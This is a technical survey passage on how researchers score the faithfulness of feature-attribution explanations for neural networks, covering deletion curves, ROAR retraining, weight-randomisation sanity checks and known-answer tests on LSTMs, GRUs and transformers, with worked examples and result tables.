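In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether attribution could identify the features whose activation had changed. Attribution did well when they added a clause expressing sentiment (AUROC 0.792) but hardly better than chance when they deleted the sentiment word (0.520). The experiment covers only one layer of one transformer. Anyone applying the same procedure to a recurrent model would also have to choose between features of the residual stream and features of the recurrent state.

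## Scoring explanations by deletion, retraining and weight randomisation

A deletion test scores an explanation by removing the features with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's output falls. The log-odds of the discretised paths and the two-sided scores of MambaLRP both came from deletion tests. These tests don't require a known correct explanation, which nobody has for a real network, but their results depend on how the network responds to damaged inputs. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by retraining the network on the damaged inputs, or by keeping the inputs intact and randomising the network's weights.

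### From flipped pixels to deleted words

Bach and colleagues evaluated LRP in 2015 by flipping the most relevant pixels in images of handwritten digits, which they called pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to photographs by replacing small square regions. In text, the natural feature to remove is a word, and Arras and colleagues compared LRP rules on LSTMs by deleting words.

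Suppose an input has $n$ features, and let $p_k$ be the output for the predicted class after the $k$ highest-ranked features have gone. The deletion score is the area under the curve of $p_k$, here with straight lines between the points:

$$\mathrm{Area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A low area is good, because it means the output fell early. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several related scores. Region perturbation averages the drop $p_0 - p_k$ over all steps and images, so a high value is good. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly if the explanation is good.

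Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look at a single cut instead of a whole curve. If $T$ is the set of the top $k$ features, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T \text{ alone}).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

Suppose a network gives "a dull awful film" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Masking "awful" lowers this to 0.80, masking "dull" lowers it to 0.85, and masking both lowers it to 0.50. The other two words have no effect. Ranking A orders the words "awful", "dull", "film", "a", and ranking B orders them "film", "awful", "dull", "a".

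| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| No words masked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One word | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two words | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Three words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency, top two words | 0.00 | 0.05 |

All three scores favour ranking A, as they should.

### Comparing deletion scores across models

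Suppose a second network gives the same probabilities, except that every mask token lowers the probability of "negative" by a further 0.10. With ranking A, the curve is 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, with an area of 0.425. With ranking B, the area is 0.525. The poor ranking on this network therefore scores better than the good ranking on the original one (0.625), although the networks differ only in how they treat masks. Subtracting the score of a random ranking would fix the comparison here, because the masks lower every area by 0.20, but it would not if the effect of a mask depended on the surrounding words.

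In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original network's drop in accuracy was mainly due to the unfamiliar input.

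How unfamiliar a grey patch is to a network depends on its training data and architecture. The same is true of text with missing words, since deleting a word changes more of the computation in an LSTM than in Kim's convolutional network. A ranking may therefore get a better deletion score on one of these networks because they respond differently to the broken sentence, not because the explanation is better.

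Comparing two rankings on the same network is safer, since both remove the same number of features. The result still depends on what replaces the removed features, as in the comparison of MambaLIFT with MambaLRP. The test also favours occlusion, because comprehensiveness for a single feature is by definition the occlusion score. Occlusion therefore always finds the best first feature to remove if it uses the same replacement as the test. This isn't guaranteed for later features, because occlusion ignores joint effects like that of "dull" and "awful".

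### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate a loss of information from the shock of an unfamiliar input. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
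4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

If the attributions found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does with random removal.

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradient values at each rectifier on the way back) all did worse than random removal, at every share of pixels removed from 10 to 90 per cent. They also did no better than a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants beat random removal by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring the maps without adding noise did only slightly better than random removal.

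Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets, some of which kept the top pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods at five levels of removal, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

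### What a retrained network can and cannot show

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network differs from the one being explained. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful explanation attributes the prediction to that pixel alone. When that pixel is removed, the retrained network learns to use the other, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence for an explanation, but that if accuracy doesn't fall, the cause can be either a bad explanation or redundant inputs.

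Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They fitted a linear model and then removed the twelve uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a useless ranking a good score.

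But all 16 features also shared a common noise term. The fitted model could use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four, which would explain why removing them hurt performance so much. In that case the model did rely on them, and a faithful explanation should give them importance. ROAR measures which features are informative about the label, which depends on the data as much as on the model.

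Song, Cha and Seo (2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) make a related criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring an attribution map without looking at the network or the image can't add information about the network, yet it usually improved the ROAR score. They compared mean accuracies for nine kinds of map, three image collections and three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons. A Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of them, and a filter that spreads the highest values improved it in 74. For ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, the counts were 78 and 76. The counts don't show the size of the changes, which was sometimes small.

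The likely reason is the shape of the removed region. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
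| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can't guess a missing object, such as a bird, the way it can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours. This casts doubt on the original ranking of methods, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of their maps. The poor results of plain gradients are open to the same doubt, since the baseline they failed to beat also depends on shape.

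### ROAR on an LSTM

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and applied it to a bidirectional LSTM with attention and to the transformer RoBERTa. They replaced words with a mask token to keep the text the same length. They then retrained the networks on the masked text, so the token was no longer outside the LSTM's training data.

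Recursive ROAR changes the procedure to deal with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network may rely on "great" alone, but if that word is removed, "liked" is enough to give the same answer. Recursive ROAR masks the top 10 per cent of words, retrains the network, computes new attributions and masks the next 10 per cent. Once "great" is masked and the network is retrained, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so that it is masked next.

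Let $p(r)$ be the performance with a share $r$ of the words masked by attribution, and $b(r)$ the performance with the same share masked at random. The summary score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

It is zero for a method that does no better than chance, and 100 per cent if performance immediately drops to its level with everything masked. The table gives the results for four of the eight datasets: sentence pairs (SNLI), long and short film reviews (IMDB and SST), and hospital records of patients with and without diabetes.

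| Data | Network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SST | LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST | RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Diabetes | LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
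| Diabetes | RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

On sentence pairs, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than chance for the LSTM. On film reviews, it was the best method for both models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that nobody can recommend one method for text in general. Attention was among the better methods for the LSTM on every dataset except SST, which contradicts some earlier verdicts against it. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was often no better.

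The reason the networks differ is less clear. RoBERTa, unlike the LSTM, was pretrained on a large body of text, so recurrence is only one of several possible causes. RoBERTa's input was also limited to 512 tokens, while the diabetes records averaged about 2,200. Madsen and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 points, and an LSTM may need more points. The plain gradient's weak scores on reviews are consistent with what Poerner and colleagues had found, since both groups took a norm, which discards the sign.

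The attributions can also leak the class label to the retrained network. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for the class "negative", the word is masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones, and the network can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Accuracy may even rise as more words are masked, as it did at one point for RoBERTa on a synthetic reading task. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

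Recursive ROAR still retrains the network at every step, so it can't evaluate the explanations of a particular LSTM already in use. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a measure for an architecture on a task. They left out SHAP because computing it for every example at every step would have taken too long.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that leaves the input intact. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and computed a new attribution map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. In a companion test, they trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it memorised them, then compared its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels.

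| Method | Result on image networks when weights are randomised |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stays almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stays almost the same |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change, but the outline of the object stays visible |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation.) The last row is mixed because the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, it stayed well above zero. Both methods in that row multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and a bright digit on a black background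 remains visible in every map. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as having passed, which leaves out the result for absolute values.

The weight randomisation test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image transformer, and the maps changed greatly. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) turned the test into a score for networks that classify time series, by averaging the similarity of the maps over all the randomised layers.

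### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can pass the test by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For matching patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

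where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and the index is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. The gradients of deep rectifier networks look rather like noise, so plain gradients have an unfair advantage. The score in *Don't Get Me Wrong* uses the same index and has the same weakness.

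Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still filter out the same features as before, such as the smooth surface of a lake. Those features cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should show this. In ResNet-34, where each block adds its result to a copy of its input, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed that layer.

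Binder and colleagues then ran a deletion test with blurred patches on the same methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the three gradient methods that had outscored them under randomisation. Binder and several of his co-authors developed LRP, so they have a stake in this result, and a deletion test is not a neutral way to compare methods. Their argument about intact lower layers also doesn't fully defend guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

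Whether a method passes the weight-randomisation test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained one network to classify the first and another to classify the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label. Both also gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper concludes that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. The result can also vary with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) singles out the explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, as passing.

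### Does the result hold for text?

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the test with integrated gradients on Inception, an image network, and on a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. On images, the outline of the object was still visible after randomisation, as Adebayo and colleagues had found, but it disappeared when they left out the multiplication by the input. On text, the scores after randomisation were little like the original ones, with or without the multiplication.

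They give two reasons. An embedding has no visible outline that could survive in the map, and a word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions, in which positive and negative terms cancel.

This explanation is sensible, but the results for images and text differ partly because they were measured differently. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text. Rank correlation on the image network also fell to about zero after the first layer, with or without the multiplication. They used ten randomisations per layer and at most ten inputs.

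BERT is a transformer, so the experiment doesn't establish what happens in LSTMs. Positive and negative terms should cancel there too, since LSTMs use the same kind of embeddings. But the procedure differs, because Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception in 17 blocks, whereas a simple LSTM classifier has only an output layer, one recurrent layer and the embeddings. The recurrent layer uses the same weights at every word, so randomising it disrupts every step at once. An LSTM could therefore appear to pass sooner than a deep convolutional network merely because it has fewer layers to randomise.

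### Whether the scores agree

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers measure faithfulness in several "inequivalent" ways. Some tests remove features, some retrain the model, and some check whether the attributions add up to the change in the output. Methods built to satisfy completeness pass the last check automatically. The survey also cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular scores correlated only weakly with one another and that the best method by one score was often the worst by another.

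Infidelity, one of the scores in the survey, shows how this can happen. It measures how well the attributions predict the effect of a change to the input. If the changes consist of removing sets of features $S$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S} a_i - \big(f(x)-f(x\setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

and lower is better. In the example of "not good", with an output of −0.6, occlusion gave the two words −1.4 and −0.5, and the Shapley values were −0.75 and 0.15. If the test removes one word at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have 0.42. If the test removes both words together, the Shapley values have zero and occlusion has 1.69. Each method is perfect on one version of the same score, and the choice of what to remove decides which one wins.

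Guo and colleagues also observe that faithfulness measures often conflict, but they claim that a single explanation can be optimal on ten of them at once. They train a network, DeepFaith, to produce such explanations, and report the best overall results on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepFaith learns from explanations that already scored well on the same ten measures.

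The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that whenever one set of features has a higher total score but a smaller effect than another, different scores could reverse the order of the totals. In "not good", removing "not" changes the output by 1.4, but removing both words changes it by 0.6. Guo and colleagues don't allow negative scores, so the total for both words can never be lower than the score for "not" alone.

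## Tests on text and number sequences where the right answer is known

Deletion, retraining and weight randomisation tests can rank the same methods differently. Several groups have therefore built tasks where they know in advance which part of the input is relevant. An attribution method passes if it gives that part the highest scores. If it doesn't, the method may have failed, or the network may have relied on something the designers didn't expect.

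### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In their 2019 evaluation paper, Arras and colleagues trained very small LSTMs to do arithmetic. Each input is a sequence of pairs of numbers, shown here as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & n_a & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_b & \cdots & 0\\ n_1 & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_t & \cdots & 0 & \cdots & n_T\end{pmatrix}$$

The two relevant numbers, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are at random positions in the top row. The numbers in the bottom row are distractors. The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. Each LSTM has a single hidden unit and a linear output layer without a constant term. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, then tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The mean squared error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

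The attribution of each relevant number should follow its value, with a negative sign for $n_b$ in subtraction, and the distractors should get zero attribution. The table gives the correlation between attribution and value for each relevant number, and the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the two relevant steps. All figures are averages over the 50 networks.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share | Subtraction: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share |
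|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |
| LRP, half each | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
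| LRP, absolute-proportional | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |

Four methods succeed on addition, but only gradient times input and the all-to-signal rule also succeed on subtraction. On subtraction, the last two rules put about 15 per cent of the attribution on the relevant steps, about the same as spreading it evenly over 13 or 14 steps would.

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the network can add up the top row. For subtraction, it needs its gates to store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate. The method's correlation with $n_a$ also varied widely across the 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

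They attribute occlusion's failure to the fact that every training sequence had two relevant numbers, which made the network's outputs unreliable when one was missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of occlusion's attribution fell on distractors, and removing a distractor leaves both relevant numbers in place. A more likely cause is that every step in the training data had a nonzero number in one of the two rows, so a step with two zeros is off-distribution wherever it occurs.

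The network may even have learned to use the distractors as a signal to hold its state. If so, they affect the output, and the answer key's value of zero for them is wrong. Gradient times input could miss this effect if the gates are saturated, and the all-to-signal rule assigns no relevance to gates, so both methods could pass the test partly because they miss an effect that occlusion detects. Arras and colleagues didn't examine how the networks subtract, so this is a guess.

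The task also suits gradient times input better than film reviews do, because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, with slopes of 1 and −1. Multiplying each number by its slope therefore gives exactly the expected answer.

### The same methods on film reviews

Arras and colleagues next tested the methods on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3 per cent of full sentences correctly. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words. They removed the words with the highest attributions for the true class from correctly classified sentences, which should lower accuracy, and the words with the lowest attributions from misclassified sentences, which should raise it.

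They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion, which deletion tests favour, scores 100 when measured by the change in the class probability.

| Method | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
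| Squared gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-proportional | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |

Gradient times input was almost perfect on the arithmetic test but achieved only 66 per cent of occlusion's effect here, while the all-to-signal rule reached 97 per cent. This result shows why Arras and colleagues call the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems.

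A method may not need to pass the arithmetic test to work well on real text. Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but came close to occlusion on the reviews, even though the deletion test doesn't inherently favor it. The arithmetic test requires attributions of the right size, while the deletion test only requires the right words to rank first. The saturation that disrupted the decomposition may also matter less in a larger network, because a single hidden unit has to do everything through one set of gates.

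### Spliced documents

To test explanations on real text with a known right answer, Poerner and colleagues mixed sentences from different documents. They took newsgroup posts on 20 topics and Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, split them into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. If a network assigns a mixture to the topic "electronics", the evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post.

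They scored each method by the pointing game, which they adapted from image recognition. A method gets a point if the word it ranks highest is in a sentence with the label the network predicted. They left out mixtures where none of the ten sentences had the predicted label. These made up 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup mixtures and almost none of the Yelp ones.

Unlike deletion, the test keeps every sentence grammatical and gives a clear lower reference for each network, the score of a randomly chosen word. Poerner and colleagues trained five architectures on the same data: a convolutional network with max pooling, a GRU, an LSTM, and two quasi-recurrent networks, which compute their gates by convolution and use recurrence only to combine the results. The table shows the scores on about 3,100 newsgroup mixtures.

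| Method | Convolutional | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Cell decomposition | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
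| DeepLIFT | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

These results are unusually direct evidence about transfer because the data and the scoring are the same for both networks. The gradient norm works on the convolutional network but is hardly better than picking a random word on the LSTM. LRP scores only 0.10 lower on the LSTM than on the convolutional network. LRP and gradient times input have the same score on the convolutional network, as the equivalence between them predicts, and differ only on the LSTM, which has gates.

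The gradient norm also does badly on the quasi-recurrent networks, whose gates don't depend on the previous hidden state, so feedback from the hidden state into the gates can't be the only reason it fails. Both LSTM types score lower than the matching GRU types for the two plain gradient methods, as we would expect from saturation in the LSTM.

LIMSSE, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on short substrings, has the highest or joint highest score for every network in the table. Its samples resemble the sentences of the mixture, and a few words are usually enough to recognise a topic. The version that uses only the predicted class has slightly lower scores, from 0.78 to 0.84.

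The Yelp results separate the methods less clearly because there are only two classes, and a random word scores 0.66 to 0.70. The gradient norm scores 0.61 to 0.70, so it is almost useless on all five networks. One of them is convolutional, so recurrence can't explain the failure there. A likelier cause is that the gradient norm has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for the predicted class from strong evidence against it, which in a two-class task is evidence for the other class.

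The answers treated as correct are sometimes wrong. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and many sentences are neutral. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the absolute scores but consider comparisons between methods valid. They also scored the methods against words that a person had marked in 188 posts, which introduced a different kind of error. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network probably learns it as a clue. LRP highlighted it, but the annotator hadn't marked it. Scoring against human annotations penalises a faithful method in such cases.

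### Finding the subject of a verb

Tests on spliced documents favor methods that find short, self-contained clues. To test connections between more distant words, Poerner and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences cut off just before a verb. The network has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope", the answer depends on "children", although "telescope" is closer to the verb. A method gets a point if its highest-scoring word is the subject. The test covers about 1.4 million correct predictions by each of four recurrent architectures.

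| Method | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Omission, one word | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
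| LIMSSE | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Always the last word | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE, the best method on spliced newsgroup posts, does no better on this task than always picking the last word. Because of its six-word limit, it tends to highlight any noun with the right grammatical number, whatever the noun's role in the sentence. Occlusion does relatively better on this task than on the newsgroup posts. Replacing one word with a zero embedding works well, and better than deleting the word, probably because deletion damages the syntax more.

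In this test, integration raises the score of gradient times input on the quasi-LSTM from 0.56 to 0.84, whereas it slightly lowered that score on the newsgroup posts. LRP and DeepLIFT are the only methods near the top in both tests, and Poerner and colleagues recommend them for all the architectures they tried.

As the last-word score shows, the subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of these sentences, so most of the test doesn't involve long distances. The methods did worse on the roughly 20,000 sentences for which a network predicted the wrong grammatical number, and people usually want explanations for such errors. On these sentences, a method gets a point if it picks any noun with the predicted number. LRP did so in 52 to 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for a random word.

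### Did the network use the subject?

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues object that the agreement test assumes the network relies on the subject. Networks often reach correct answers through accidental patterns in the data. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" already indicates a plural verb, and Poerner and colleagues accept that a network could reasonably use it.

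*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) partly supports the assumption. It reports that the better LSTMs distinguish subjects from other nouns, the better they do on number agreement. But this finding relies on LRP, one of the methods being tested, so it isn't an independent check.

The objection has more force against low scores than against high ones. None of the methods uses information about grammar, so if LRP picks the subject in 86 per cent of sentences, the simplest explanation is that the LSTM uses the subject and LRP detects it. A low score alone could mean either that the method failed or that the LSTM didn't use the subject. But LIMSSE picked the subject in 67 per cent of the same sentences with the same LSTM, and the network's behaviour can't explain a difference between two methods applied to it. The comparison is therefore still valid, unless one of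 the methods favours subjects for some unrelated reason.

### A model that ignores most of the words

Camburu and colleagues wanted a test that makes no assumption about what a sensible network would do. They used an existing type of model with two parts, both recurrent convolutional networks. A selector takes in the whole text and selects some of the words, and a predictor computes the output from those words alone. The other words can therefore affect the output only by influencing which words the selector picks.

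But the selector receives the words it leaves out, and its choices can pass on information about them. Suppose it selects only "very" when the text contains "very good", only "not" when it contains "not good", and "good" otherwise. The predictor can then give the right rating in the first two cases without receiving the word "good". Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake.

To exclude handshakes, they ran the model again on the selected words alone. Let $S(x)$ be the words selected from text $x$, and $p$ the predictor, so that the model's output is $f(x) = p(S(x))$. If the selector keeps all of these words the second time, so that $S(S(x)) = S(x)$, then

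$$f(S(x)) = p(S(S(x))) = p(S(x)) = f(x).$$

Removing all the unselected words at once therefore leaves the output unchanged. In the example, the selector selects nothing when given only "very", so the text fails the check and is excluded from the test.

They trained three such models on beer reviews to predict the ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. The check removed 16 to 72 per cent of the reviews. They then kept only reviews with at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal changes the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This left 44,623 test cases across the three models. A typical review had around 140 words, of which the model selected 9 to 17, and only one or two were clearly relevant.

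The tests covered LIME, SHAP and L2X. L2X trains a second network to pick a fixed number of words that are most informative about the model's output. The "top word" columns give the percentage of reviews in which the method ranks a word the model ignored highest. The "any error" columns give the percentage in which it ranks at least one ignored word above a clearly relevant one.

| Method | Appearance: top word | Any error | Aroma: top word | Any error | Palate: top word | Any error |
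|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.24 | 24.39 | 14.79 | 32.08 | 2.92 | 13.93 |
| SHAP | 4.74 | 16.81 | 4.24 | 13.53 | 2.65 | 9.20 |
| L2X | 6.58 | 28.85 | 12.95 | 31.61 | 12.77 | 29.83 |

A random ranking would put an ignored word first in roughly nine reviews out of ten, so all three methods extract real information. But a user who trusts LIME's top word for aroma would be misled about once in seven reviews. In one palate review, the model relied only on "gorgeous", while L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. A human judge would think L2X's list explained the palate rating better.

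Camburu and colleagues also counted how many ignored words ranked above a clearly relevant one. SHAP averaged about one such word per review for appearance and aroma but 9.25 for palate, with a reported standard deviation of 9.70. These figures can't all be right, because if only 9.2 per cent of the reviews contain any error, an average of 9.25 requires a standard deviation of at least 29.

### What counts as an error

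The proof covers only the removal of all the unselected words at once. Removing just some of them could still change the output, for example if two of them cancel each other out. Camburu acknowledges this in her thesis and calls the test a sanity check.

The beer test can also penalize SHAP for correct answers. Consider a model that returns 0.7 if a text contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 otherwise. For a text with both words, the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would matter if "nice" were absent. The smallest set of words that produces the same output contains only "nice". If the selector leaves out a backup word like "good", the test counts any credit for it as an error. Camburu suggests running the model on the unselected words alone. If the output differs from the output for an empty text, those words contain backup evidence.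 She left this check to later work, so it is unknown how many of SHAP's errors are of this kind. Backup words don't explain L2X's errors, since L2X aims for the small set, and it still did worse than SHAP on both measures for all three models. This is probably partly because L2X has to select a fixed number of words, between 13 and 23 here.

The beer test provides little evidence about LRP or gradients. The predictor receives only the words that the selector picks, so a method that passes credit back through the predictor would automatically give every other word zero credit.

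### LSTMs with weights set by hand

Choosing a network's weights by hand is a more radical way to know what it uses. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs this way and applied occlusion, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP to them. The simplest LSTM checks whether a string contains more a's than b's. The value of its one cell rises by 0.46 for each a and falls by 0.46 for each b, and the score for "true" is the tanh of that value.

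All letters should get scores of about the same size, positive for "a" and negative for "b". For the string "aaab", the cell ends at 0.92 and the output is 0.73. Occlusion gives each "a" a score of 0.30 and the "b" a score of −0.15. The signs are right, but the sizes differ because the tanh flattens as its input grows. Hao counts this as good behaviour. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also behave well. However, the score for "false" is a constant, so every letter gets zero if a user asks why the network answered "false".

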